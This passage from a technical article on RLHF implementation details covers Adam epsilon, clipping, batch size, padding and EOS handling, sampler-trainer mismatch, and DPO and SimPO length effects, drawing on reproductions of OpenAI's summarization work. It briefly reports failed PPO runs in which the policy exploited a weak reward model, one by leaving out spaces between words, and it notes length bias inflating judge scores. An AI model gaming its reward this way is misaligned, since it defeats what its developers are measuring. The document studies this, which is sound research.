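where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient and $\hat v$ a running average of its square. When the gradient is steady, the numerator and the square root nearly cancel, so each weight moves by about $\alpha$ per step however large the gradient is. The constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and it also shrinks the steps of weights whose gradients are small.

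Suppose a weight has a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$. With PyTorch's default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, Adam moves the weight by $0.99\alpha$ per step, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With TensorFlow's default of $10^{-7}$, it moves the weight by $0.91\alpha$, and with the $10^{-5}$ in OpenAI's PPO code, by $0.09\alpha$. A researcher who reimplements that code in PyTorch and keeps the default $\varepsilon$ would move such weights about eleven times as far per step.

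Setting $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ in both libraries still does not make them match. Both correct the running averages, which start at zero and are too small at first, but TensorFlow adds $\varepsilon$ before that correction and PyTorch adds it after. On the first step, with Adam's usual settings, this makes PyTorch's effective $\varepsilon$ about 32 times smaller than TensorFlow's, so the weight in the example would move 29 times as far in PyTorch. The gap closes over roughly the first thousand steps.

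Huang and colleagues measured the consequences in RLHF by recording the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's TensorFlow program and training on them with each version of Adam. After two epochs, the approximate KL divergence from the initial policy was 0.00037 with TensorFlow's Adam and 0.0024 with PyTorch's. With PyTorch's Adam, the clip also took effect 4.4 times as often, and the largest probability ratio was 1.81 instead of 1.23. When they wrote a TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch, the KL divergence returned to 0.00037, which suggests that the optimizer caused the difference.

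The two versions of Adam performed about the same on GPT-2, but on the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the KL divergence from the reference model. In one run it reached 17.5, almost three times the controller's target. Andrychowicz and colleagues had seen no effect from $\varepsilon$ in robot control. Their networks started with random weights, so a few oversized first steps did little harm. A language model starts with weights that already work, so the larger first steps from PyTorch's version can damage it.

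### Gradient clipping and passes over the data

OpenAI's PPO code clips gradients whose norm exceeds 0.5. With Adam, shrinking every gradient by the same factor changes the updates very little, because Adam divides by a running estimate of gradient size and the factor cancels. Clipping matters when one gradient is far larger than those from nearby steps, or when the clipped gradients are small enough that $\varepsilon$, the constant Adam adds to the denominator, affects the update.

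Gradient clipping can also link policy and critic networks that should be independent, because OpenAI's code clips their combined gradient. If the policy's gradient has a length of 0.3 and the critic's a length of 4, the combined length is about 4.01, and the code multiplies both gradients by 0.125 to bring it down to 0.5. The policy's gradient shrinks to about 0.04 because the critic made a large error. Zheng and colleagues tested gradient clipping on their language model and list it among the less critical choices.

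The number of passes over each batch more directly affects how far the policy can move. Each Adam step is about $\alpha$ long, so the distance the policy can move in one update grows with the number of steps, which is the number of passes times the number of minibatches. A batch of 512 responses gives four steps per pass with minibatches of 128 and sixteen with minibatches of 32. Changing the minibatch size without adjusting the learning rate therefore changes how far the policy can move.

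The ICLR Blog Track guide warns against a related mistake, drawing each minibatch at random from the whole batch instead of shuffling the batch and dividing it up. With random draws, a pass misses about 37% of the data on average and repeats some of the rest.

Early stopping limits the number of passes over a batch according to how far the policy has moved. After each minibatch or pass, the program estimates the KL divergence between the policy that collected the data and the current one, usually from the same log-probabilities it needs for the clip. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the program skips the remaining passes and collects new data. Early stopping limits the change between successive policies, so it does not replace the penalty on distance from the reference model. It also makes the number of passes depend on other implementation details. With a threshold of 0.002, Huang and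 colleagues' PyTorch run would have stopped early, while their TensorFlow run would have continued with the same data and learning rate.

### Why small batches are noisy

Each update estimates the advantages from one batch, and the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of samples. An estimate from 64 responses is therefore about 2.8 times as noisy as one from 512. Hard tasks make this worse because successes are rare. If the policy solves one problem in 25, a batch of 512 contains about 20 successes, while a batch of 64 contains two or three, and about 7% of batches of 64 contain none.

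A PPO batch with no successes contains very little information about how to improve the policy, but its advantages are not all zero because the critic's predictions still vary from token to token. Advantage normalization scales up those prediction errors to a standard deviation of 1, and the policy then gets a full-sized update based on them. Xu and colleagues found that PPO with a batch size of 64 could leave a code model worse than it was before training.

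In ordinary supervised training, developers can compensate for a smaller batch by lowering the learning rate. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2022) shows that this does not work for PPO because of how it controls the size of its updates. If a program uses 512 responses in one update, the clip allows a token to become 1.2 times as likely. If it splits them into four batches and updates on each, the clip restarts from the latest policy each time, so the token can become 2.1 times as likely from the same data. The paper's solution is to use one policy to record how the data was collected and another as the point from which the program measures movement, whereas PPO uses the old policy for both.

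### One learning rate for two methods

All of these settings affect how large a learning rate a method can tolerate, so comparing two methods at the same rate can be unfair. Suppose methods A and B both start from a model that scores 50, and each can raise the score to 60. A reaches its best score when the weights have moved by 0.01, B when they have moved by 0.001, and moving further damages the model. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps in a steady direction at $10^{-5}$ move it by about 0.01. At that rate A scores 60, while B has moved the weights ten times too far and may score below 50. At $10^{-6}$, B scores 60 and A, a tenth of the way to its best point, scores about 51. The choice of a shared learning rate therefore determines which method looks better, although both can reach 60.

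Different methods can need different learning rates. In Engstrom and colleagues' search, for example, PPO without its clip needed a much lower learning rate than full PPO, and it might well have performed much worse at full PPO's rate.

Xu and colleagues trained PPO with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and DPO with $10^{-6}$. They report a search over DPO's batch size but none over either learning rate, so their results don't show how much a better learning rate for DPO would have reduced PPO's lead.

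## Details specific to language models: tokens, masks and log-probabilities

A language model ends its own responses by writing a special end-of-sequence (EOS) token, whereas in robot control the simulator ends the episode. Its responses therefore differ in length, and the code has to find where each one ends, score it there and exclude everything after that point from the calculation. Few papers describe these steps, and the fullest public accounts come from two attempts to reproduce OpenAI's early RLHF programs.

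### The two reproductions

OpenAI's 2019 project trained GPT-2 to continue passages in a positive or descriptive style. In their 2023 guide, Huang and colleagues rebuilt its code in PyTorch and compared the two programs' learning curves. The original code depends on an old version of TensorFlow that newer GPUs do not support, and the only suitable machine they found was an Amazon server with eight older GPUs at $31 an hour. Part of OpenAI's dataset had been lost, so they used similar public text. The curves were nearly identical on both style tasks.

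The match shows that the copied details together are enough to recreate OpenAI's results on those tasks, but not that each one is necessary, because the new program copied them all. The guide tests only two details separately, the version of Adam and the handling of sampling temperature. Huang and colleagues did not reproduce the 2019 project's summarization results. One run took almost four days, which would cost about $3,000 at Amazon's price, and training was brittle, with the policy overfitting even as the reward rose.

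Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's Reddit summarization project in 2024, training the same Pythia models as in the reward-whitening ablation with four seeds for each size. They used 116,722 posts with human summaries for SFT, 92,858 comparisons for the reward model, and a million sampled summaries for PPO, so PPO used each post between eight and nine times. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ throughout. Their paper lists 25 details, most of them about data and tokens.

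### Padding and end-of-sequence tokens

Programs need to mask padding in the loss as well as in advantage normalization, and the choice of padding token can make the mask hide too much. GPT-2 has no padding token because its pretraining packed texts end to end. Programmers commonly pad with the EOS token, but the mask then hides the real EOS as well. SFT therefore never teaches the model to write EOS, and the model often keeps writing past the end of its summary. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token, and the models they trained with one learned to stop.

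When a program generates text, the prompt's padding must go on the left so that the first new token directly follows the last real one, but reward model training pads on the right. Language models also number tokens by position, and padding must not change the real tokens' numbers. Suppose a prompt has one real token followed by two padding tokens, and a three-token response comes next. OpenAI's 2019 code numbers the six positions 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the response gets the same numbers as it would without padding. With correct position numbers, switching the padding side changed the 6.9-billion-weight reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

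### Where the program reads the reward

A reward model outputs a number after every token, but its training loss uses only one of them, which in the 2024 reproduction is the number at the EOS token. The numbers at other positions are almost always negative and mean little. For one summary ending in "leave me alone?" and an EOS token, the reward model outputs −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65 over the last five tokens. The correct score is 0.65, but reading one token too early gives 0.24, and two tokens too early gives −1.83.

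The program finds the EOS token by looking for the first padding token and stepping back one. If one token served as both EOS and padding, the same code would stop at the question mark. OpenAI's own code may read the score at a different token. According to the 2023 guide, its summarization program uses the token before the EOS, while the 2024 reproduction uses the EOS itself. Either position can work if the program uses the same one to train the reward model and to score the policy.

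A response with no EOS token has no valid score. OpenAI's 2019 program always sampled 24 tokens, even past an EOS. It cut the text at the first full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and gave a fixed reward of −1 if there was none. For summaries, Huang and colleagues sample 53 tokens, cut the text at the first EOS, and give −1 if there is none. They inferred from the 2019 code that OpenAI's summarization project used this penalty too. The penalty also limits length, since any summary that needs more than 53 tokens earns −1.

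The length limit depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI's filtered human summaries are at most 48 tokens long with GPT-2's tokenizer but up to 53 with Pythia's. A team that switched to Pythia and kept the limit of 48 would penalize the policy for writing summaries as long as some of the human ones.

### Truncating prompts

The summarization program allows 512 tokens for a prompt, which consists of the forum's name, the post's title, the post and the cue "TL;DR:". If the prompt is too long, the program deletes the last paragraph of the post and keeps the cue. Cutting off the tokens past 512 would instead remove the cue and could end the post in the middle of a sentence. In one example, deleting the paragraph shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449, which removes 70 tokens when the prompt was only seven over the limit. If the human summary mentions something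 from the deleted paragraph, that information is missing from the model's input.

The prompt also has no space after "TL;DR:", and every summary starts with a space. Tokenizers of this kind usually treat a word and the space before it as a single token. A prompt that ended in a space would force the model to continue with word forms that rarely start a sentence in its training data.

### Dropout and sampling temperature

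PPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token, so both must come from the same calculation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the calculation changes from one pass to the next. For example, a token's log-probability might be −1.0 when recorded and −1.25 when recomputed with different parts switched off. The ratio is then $e^{-0.25} \approx 0.78$, which is outside the clip's range of 0.8 to 1.2 even though no weight has changed. Dropout also makes the policy appear to differ from an identical reference model, which distorts the KL penalty. Both reproductions turn dropout off.

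The sampling temperature causes a similar problem. Programs divide the model's raw scores, or logits, by the temperature before sampling, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 1, the likelier token has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.81 at 0.7. A program that samples at 0.7 but omits the division when it computes log-probabilities records a probability of 0.73 for a token that it sampled with probability 0.81. In an informal test of this mistake, Huang and colleagues found that the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

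### Starting weights for the reward and value heads

The reward model and the critic each need a new final layer, called a head. OpenAI draws the reward head's weights at random with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of values the model holds for each token. OpenAI's code includes the square root, but its summarization paper omits it. With $d = 1{,}280$, following the paper would make the initial weights about 36 times too small. Training might correct this, but one pass through the data at a low learning rate leaves limited time to do so.

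The 2019 code initializes the critic's head to zero, so the critic at first predicts zero for every token. Ignoring the KL penalty, each token's initial advantage is then the final score multiplied by $\lambda$ for each token after it. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 20 places before the end gets 36% of the score. The 2024 program instead initializes the whole critic as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved the first updates and reduced drift. But the critic then also starts with the reward model's negative outputs at early tokens, and has to learn to predict the final outcome from there. Neither reproduction compares the two initializations.

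### What the Pythia models showed

Results improved with model size at each stage. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on held-out human choices and how often they agreed with GPT-3.5.

| Model size (weights) | Accuracy on human choices | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The accuracies are low partly because the validation data compare 241 different pairs of summary-writing models, while the training data compare only 47. After PPO, GPT-3.5 judged the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries better than the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. They are more than two and five times as large as OpenAI's model, so this result shows that the pipeline works and improves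 with scale, but not that the reproduction is better than the original at equal size.

Length complicates the comparison because the PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, PPO still beat SFT at every length.

Two PPO runs of the smallest model failed, with KL divergences from the SFT model of about 50 and 85. These runs earned a higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to leave out the spaces between words. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 less than half the time, which may explain how a policy could score well with one and poorly with the other. The code and settings were the same for every seed, so a single run could have made this recipe appear to work or to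 fail, depending on the seed.

Among the PPO details, the paper ablates only reward whitening. Huang and colleagues also trained DPO with the reward model's settings and order of comparisons, and DPO's implicit reward predicted held-out choices less accurately than the reward model did at all three model sizes. They suspect that one cause is which tokens enter the loss, since the reward model's loss uses only the EOS token and DPO's uses every response token. The working pipeline included the separate padding token, the truncation rule, the −1 penalty, the disabled dropout and the head initialization, but the paper doesn't measure what each contributed.

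### Why the sampler and the trainer disagree

PPO and GRPO are on-policy methods, so they assume the responses come from the policy being updated. Most current systems generate responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients in a separate trainer such as PyTorch's FSDP. Both load the same weights, but they use different low-level routines and add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. Many systems use bf16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. The rounding differences pass from layer to layer and change the final probabilities.

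In 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues reported that vLLM and FSDP could give significantly different token probabilities for the same weights. In extreme cases, one gave a token a probability of 1 and the other 0. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks a token goes through, and that changes all the later computation.

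Rounding is only one cause. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also list the following:

- An asynchronous system keeps sampling with old weights while the trainer moves on.
- Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest, so the probability that the sampler reports may not be the one it used.
- If the system passes responses to the trainer as text, the trainer may split that text into different tokens from those the sampler chose.
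- Dropping responses because of their reward, or postponing long ones, leaves a batch that no longer represents what the sampler writes.

The last three can be fixed directly by reporting the probabilities actually used, passing token IDs instead of text, and choosing responses without regard to their outcome. Old weights and rounding remain problems even in a carefully written system.

### How small errors add up

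Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for each token differ by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the probabilities differ by about 1%. The error for a whole response is the sum of the errors on its tokens, so its standard deviation is 0.1 after 100 tokens and 1 after 10,000.

The exact correction, importance sampling, multiplies each response's contribution by a weight $w$, the probability of the response under the trainer divided by its probability under the sampler. When the weights are uneven, a few responses dominate the batch. Swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for a training library, measures this with the effective sample size,

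$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\right]},$$

which is 1 when all the weights are equal. For the example, it works out as follows.

| Response length (tokens) | Range of weights for about two thirds of responses | Effective sample size | What a batch of 512 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.99 | 507 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 to 1.30 | 0.90 | 463 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 to 1.65 | 0.37 | 188 |
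| 30,000 | 0.04 to 1.26 | 0.05 | 25 |

The exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens, so an error that barely matters for a Reddit summary can make it useless for a long chain of reasoning with thousands of tokens. Weighting each token separately avoids this product, but it corrects only the choice of each token given the text before it, not the effect of the mismatch on how often that text comes up.

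Real errors are less uniform than in the example. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap in log-probability between sampler and trainer while training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The average gap per batch was small, but the largest was often near 1.0. A gap of 1.0 on a single token changes a response's weight by a factor of 2.7. In one response from the larger Qwen3-8B, the sampler produced "The problem states that", while the trainer's most likely token after "states" was a colon and a line break.

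### What the mismatch does to training

The same paper introduces VeXact, a sampling program whose log-probabilities match the trainer's exactly, to isolate the effect of the mismatch. The experiments compared VeXact with vLLM, using REINFORCE for both. REINFORCE takes one gradient step per batch, so repeated steps on old data could not explain a difference between the runs. On the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its reward on AIME 2024 problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 on AIME 2024.

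The old probability in the PPO or GRPO ratio can come from either the sampler or the trainer. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the trainer gives it 0.5 with the same weights. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the ratio starts at 1 despite the mismatch. If the program uses the sampler's probability, the ratio starts at 0.625, below the clip's lower limit, before any training. A token with a negative advantage then gets no gradient, so the update does not make it less likely.

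Recomputed probabilities and the sampler's probabilities both failed in the GRPO experiments on Qwen3-1.7B. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to near zero after about step 1,665. With the sampler's probabilities, it dropped to about 0.4 but did not collapse. In the recomputed run, the estimated KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed close to VeXact's during the first decline because the trainer computed both probabilities. Early stopping based on this estimate would therefore have missed that decline.

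### Precision and importance weights

Some remedies reduce the mismatch itself. Running both the sampler and the trainer in FP16, another 16-bit format, cuts the rounding error to about an eighth of bf16's, but FP16 covers a much smaller range of numbers. Li and colleagues also list two remedies from 2025, 32-bit precision for the model's last layer and routines whose results do not change with the batch size. For mixture-of-experts models, replaying the sampler's routing makes the trainer use the same subnetworks.

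Other remedies leave the gap between sampler and trainer in place and correct the gradient. Weighting each token by its exact probability ratio is impractical because a few extreme ratios can dominate an update. Truncated importance sampling caps each token's ratio, often at 2, which introduces some bias. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this stabilized training even when the sampler used heavily compressed weights. verl, a widely used training library, includes such corrections. It separates the policy that collected the data from the policy the clip measures movement against, as in the batch-size method by Hilton and colleagues. Swift can also log the effective sample size and similar measures without changing the training.

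A fixed cap treats confident and unconfident tokens differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ratio for a token with trainer probability $p$ is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If $\varepsilon = 1$, the ratio is 2.55 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. A cap of 2 truncates the first and ignores the second, although the programs disagree equally about both. Their method caps the ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant, so that the limit on $\varepsilon$ is the same at every probability.

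This method had the highest average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models that Yu and colleagues tested. For near-certain tokens, however, the cap becomes narrower than the rounding error in the stored log-probabilities, so the program would correct differences caused only by rounding. To prevent this, they keep $1-p$ at or above 0.005 when they compute the cap. Without that floor, average accuracy fell from 34.78 to 29.02.

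### Old weights need a different correction

Li and colleagues tested corrections for two causes of mismatch separately, training Qwen3-0.6B on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle. One sampler used weights compressed to 8 bits. The other used the trainer's usual bf16 format but kept the initial weights for all 40 training steps. The table shows test accuracy, which was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training without a mismatch.

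| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| PPO's clip | 26.2% | 0.0% |

The gradient of a token's log-probability averages to zero over the trainer's own samples, but not over another program's. The nonzero average biases training by pulling the trainer towards the sampler's probabilities when a response is going well and pushing it away when the response is going badly. Score centering corrects for this by subtracting the gradient's average over the sampler's tokens. That works well for the 8-bit sampler because the rounding error stays roughly constant. When the sampler has old weights, the gap between it and the trainer grows with every update, and the bias that remains after centering makes the next gap larger.

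PPO's 0.0% depends on which policy the clip uses as its reference. Li and colleagues used the trainer's weights from just before each batch. They cite earlier work in which PPO coped with old weights, and they attribute the difference to the choice of reference policy. Clipping relative to the weights the sampler is using limits the total gap between the sampler and the trainer, but when the reference is the trainer's latest weights, the limit restarts at every batch and the gap can keep growing.

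The learning rate also matters because it controls how far the trainer's weights move while the sampler's stay fixed. Li and colleagues cite a finding that collapse in asynchronous GRPO scales with the product of the learning rate and the age of the sampler's weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch is an optimization problem that a suitable learning-rate schedule can fix. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) replaces GRPO's objective with one designed for data from another policy. The results in the table come from 40-step runs, but the worst collapse in the VeXact comparison came after more than 1,600 steps, so a correction that looks sufficient in a short test may still fail in a full training run.

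## Choices inside DPO and its variants

DPO trains on a fixed set of response pairs, so it has no sampler that can be inconsistent with the trainer, no critic and no rewards to whiten. Many developers use it instead of PPO for that reason, but they still have to choose $\beta$, the learning rate, the number of epochs (passes over the data), the starting model and the reference model. They also have to choose whether to sum or average the log-probabilities of each response's tokens. A poor choice can leave the model worse than before training.

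### Beta, the learning rate and epochs

In DPO, $\beta$ determines how far the policy has to move before a preference pair has little effect on it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.12 once the preferred response's log-probability, measured relative to the reference model, has risen by 20 more than the rejected one's. With $\beta = 0.01$, the difference has to reach 200 for the weight to fall that far. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model.

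The learning rate and the number of steps limit how far the policy can move from the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ shrinks the gradient, but Adam keeps the steps about the same size. A $\beta$ that is safe in a short run can therefore be too small in a long one.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for fine-tuning language models, includes a small DPO experiment. Every run started from the same SFT model, which scored 55.7 on average over a set of benchmarks, and used a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them. Averaging makes the implicit rewards much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger. For a 100-token response, a $\beta$ of 10 with averaging is equivalent to 0.1 with summing.

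| Learning rate | Epochs | $\beta$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 2 | 46.8 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 5 | 53.4 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 10 | 55.2 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 15 | 55.7 |
| $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3 | 5 | 56.1 |
| $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 5 | 57.3 |

With three epochs at the higher learning rate, no value of $\beta$ improved on the SFT model, and $\beta = 2$ lowered the score by almost nine points. Raising $\beta$ only brought the score back to the SFT model's level. At $\beta = 5$, training for one epoch instead of three added 3.9 points, and cutting the learning rate to a fifth added 2.7. The table has one score per setting, so differences of a point may be noise. Its only run of ordinary DPO used three epochs and scored 55.2. Ordinary DPO might also have scored higher with one epoch, but the table has no such run.

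The best learning rate can change with the preference data. When the same project trained a 70-billion-parameter model on one mixture, a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ scored 72.7 and a rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$ scored 71.2. On another mixture, the lower rate scored higher, 74.4 to 71.1.

Evidence on $\beta$ for ordinary DPO is mixed. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that lowering $\beta$ raised scores but made them vary more between runs, and recommends 0.05 as a compromise. Xu and colleagues' DPO scores barely changed between $\beta$ values of 0.05 and 0.2.

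### The starting model and the reference model

DPO normally uses the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the model they have on the preferred responses, so that the reference model assigns reasonable probabilities to responses like those in the dataset.

The starting weight of each pair depends on whether the program copies the reference model before or after this fine-tuning step. If it copies the model afterwards, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. If it copies the model beforehand, the preferred responses start with a higher reward. For example, if fine-tuning raised the log-probability of a preferred response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 4, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the pair starts with a reward gap of 0.6 and a weight of 0.35, so DPO learns less from it.

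*Pre-DPO* (2025) uses a reference model that differs from the starting model, and it generally needed a larger $\beta$ than ordinary DPO. A published value of $\beta$ is therefore a poor guide for an implementation that uses a different reference model.

### How summed log-probabilities lengthen answers

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the response's tokens:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

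Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the policy makes every token in both answers 1% more likely than the reference model does, each token adds about 0.001 to its answer's reward. The preferred answer's reward is then about 0.2 and the rejected one's about 0.1, so the loss falls only because the preferred answer is longer. Averaging over tokens instead of summing them would make the two rewards equal.

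A policy can make nearly every token slightly more likely by making the EOS token less likely. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, so its answers average 100 tokens. If the policy lowers that chance to 0.5%, its answers average 200 tokens, the EOS token becomes half as likely, and every other token becomes about 0.5% more likely. Both answers in a preference pair contain one EOS token, so the lower EOS probability cancels when DPO compares them. If one answer is 100 tokens longer and $\beta = 0.1$, its reward rises relative to the other's by $0.1 \times 100 \times 0.005 = 0.05$.

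Pairs in which the preferred answer is shorter push the other way. All pairs have equal weight at the start of training, so in this simple model the overall push depends on the average difference in length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) measured that difference in two human preference datasets. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the HH dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summarization data. These gaps are small, but nearly every update can push the stopping rate the same way, whereas what makes one answer better than another differs from pair to pair.

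Many automated judges prefer longer answers, so the change also raises benchmark scores. A researcher who looks only at the win rate may mistake the higher scores for better quality.

Averaging reduces this incentive without removing it, because a longer answer spreads the drop in log-probability from its less likely EOS over more tokens. In the example, averaging with $\beta = 10$ would still widen the gap by 0.035. With averaging, however, the effect fades for long answers. For answers of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, it is still 0.05 with summing but only 0.0006 with averaging.

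### Park and colleagues' experiments on length

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on both datasets using the original DPO code, with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05. On average, the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ gave longer answers.

On HH with $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO model's answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of an epoch. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, after which only length and KL divergence kept rising. Rafailov and colleagues had seen DPO reach its best score within a few hundred steps, and this result suggests that some of that quick progress was a gain in length.

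To counteract the effect, Park and colleagues add $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the reward gap inside the DPO loss. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the 200- and 100-token answers, the added term is $1$ if the preferred answer is longer, which lowers a new pair's weight from 0.5 to 0.27, and $-1$ if it is shorter, which raises the weight to 0.73. At the same $\beta$, this made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate. Ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$ also gave shorter answers, but at similar lengths the corrected models had win rates up to about 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on the summaries.

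Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward was barely related to answer length on the dataset's own answers. On answers written by the trained policy, length explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in reward. Checking only the preference data would therefore have missed the length bias. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later changed how DPO computes the likelihood of a response and reported answers 10% to 40% shorter, with better scores.

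### SimPO's three changes

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) is the best-known variant that averages log-probabilities. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define its loss as

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

It averages over tokens, drops the reference model, and adds a target margin $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount in PPO).

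SimPO drops DPO's reference model, so it needs to average each answer's log-probability over its tokens. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected answer has 100, and the tokens in both have an average log-probability of −1. The sums are −200 and −100, so the preferred answer starts 100 behind only because it is longer. DPO removes this gap by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, and SimPO removes it by averaging, which gives both answers −1. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the Mistral model they trained wrote long, repetitive text and its win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

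The DPO loss can also be rearranged to look like SimPO's, with a margin for each pair equal to $\beta$ times the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. SimPO replaces those margins with one constant, $\gamma$. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the Mistral score from 21.5% to 16.8%, but the score of a stronger version of Mistral fell by only 1.2 points.

The margin $\gamma$ is hard to tune because its effect depends on $\beta$. A pair's weight falls below one half once the average log-probability per token of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one by $\gamma/\beta$. For $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ the threshold is 0.5, so the preferred response's tokens are typically about 1.65 times as likely as the rejected one's. For $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 3$ the threshold is 0.3.

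SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed fairly small anyway, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pretrained models. They also note that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates. SimPO ran about 20% faster than DPO and used about 10% less memory per GPU. Most of the memory saving arises because DPO code usually keeps the reference model in memory. That model is frozen, so a program can instead compute its log-probabilities in advance and then remove it.

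### The reported gains

Meng and colleagues used two main benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and the score used here is a win rate adjusted for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 harder, mostly technical questions, and its scores are not adjusted for length. "Base" means Meng and colleagues did the SFT themselves, and "instruct" means they started from a developer's finished chat model.

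| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct, better preference labels | 48.2 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 36.5 |
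| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 67.8 | 72.4 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

SimPO leads DPO by about four to six points on AlpacaEval 2 throughout. On Arena-Hard, its lead is 1.3 points or less for the three strongest models, which is within the margin of error. With the better labels, both methods have an unadjusted win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO leads only after the adjustment for length, because its answers are shorter. In three of the four original comparisons, however, SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's.

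### The tuning behind the gains

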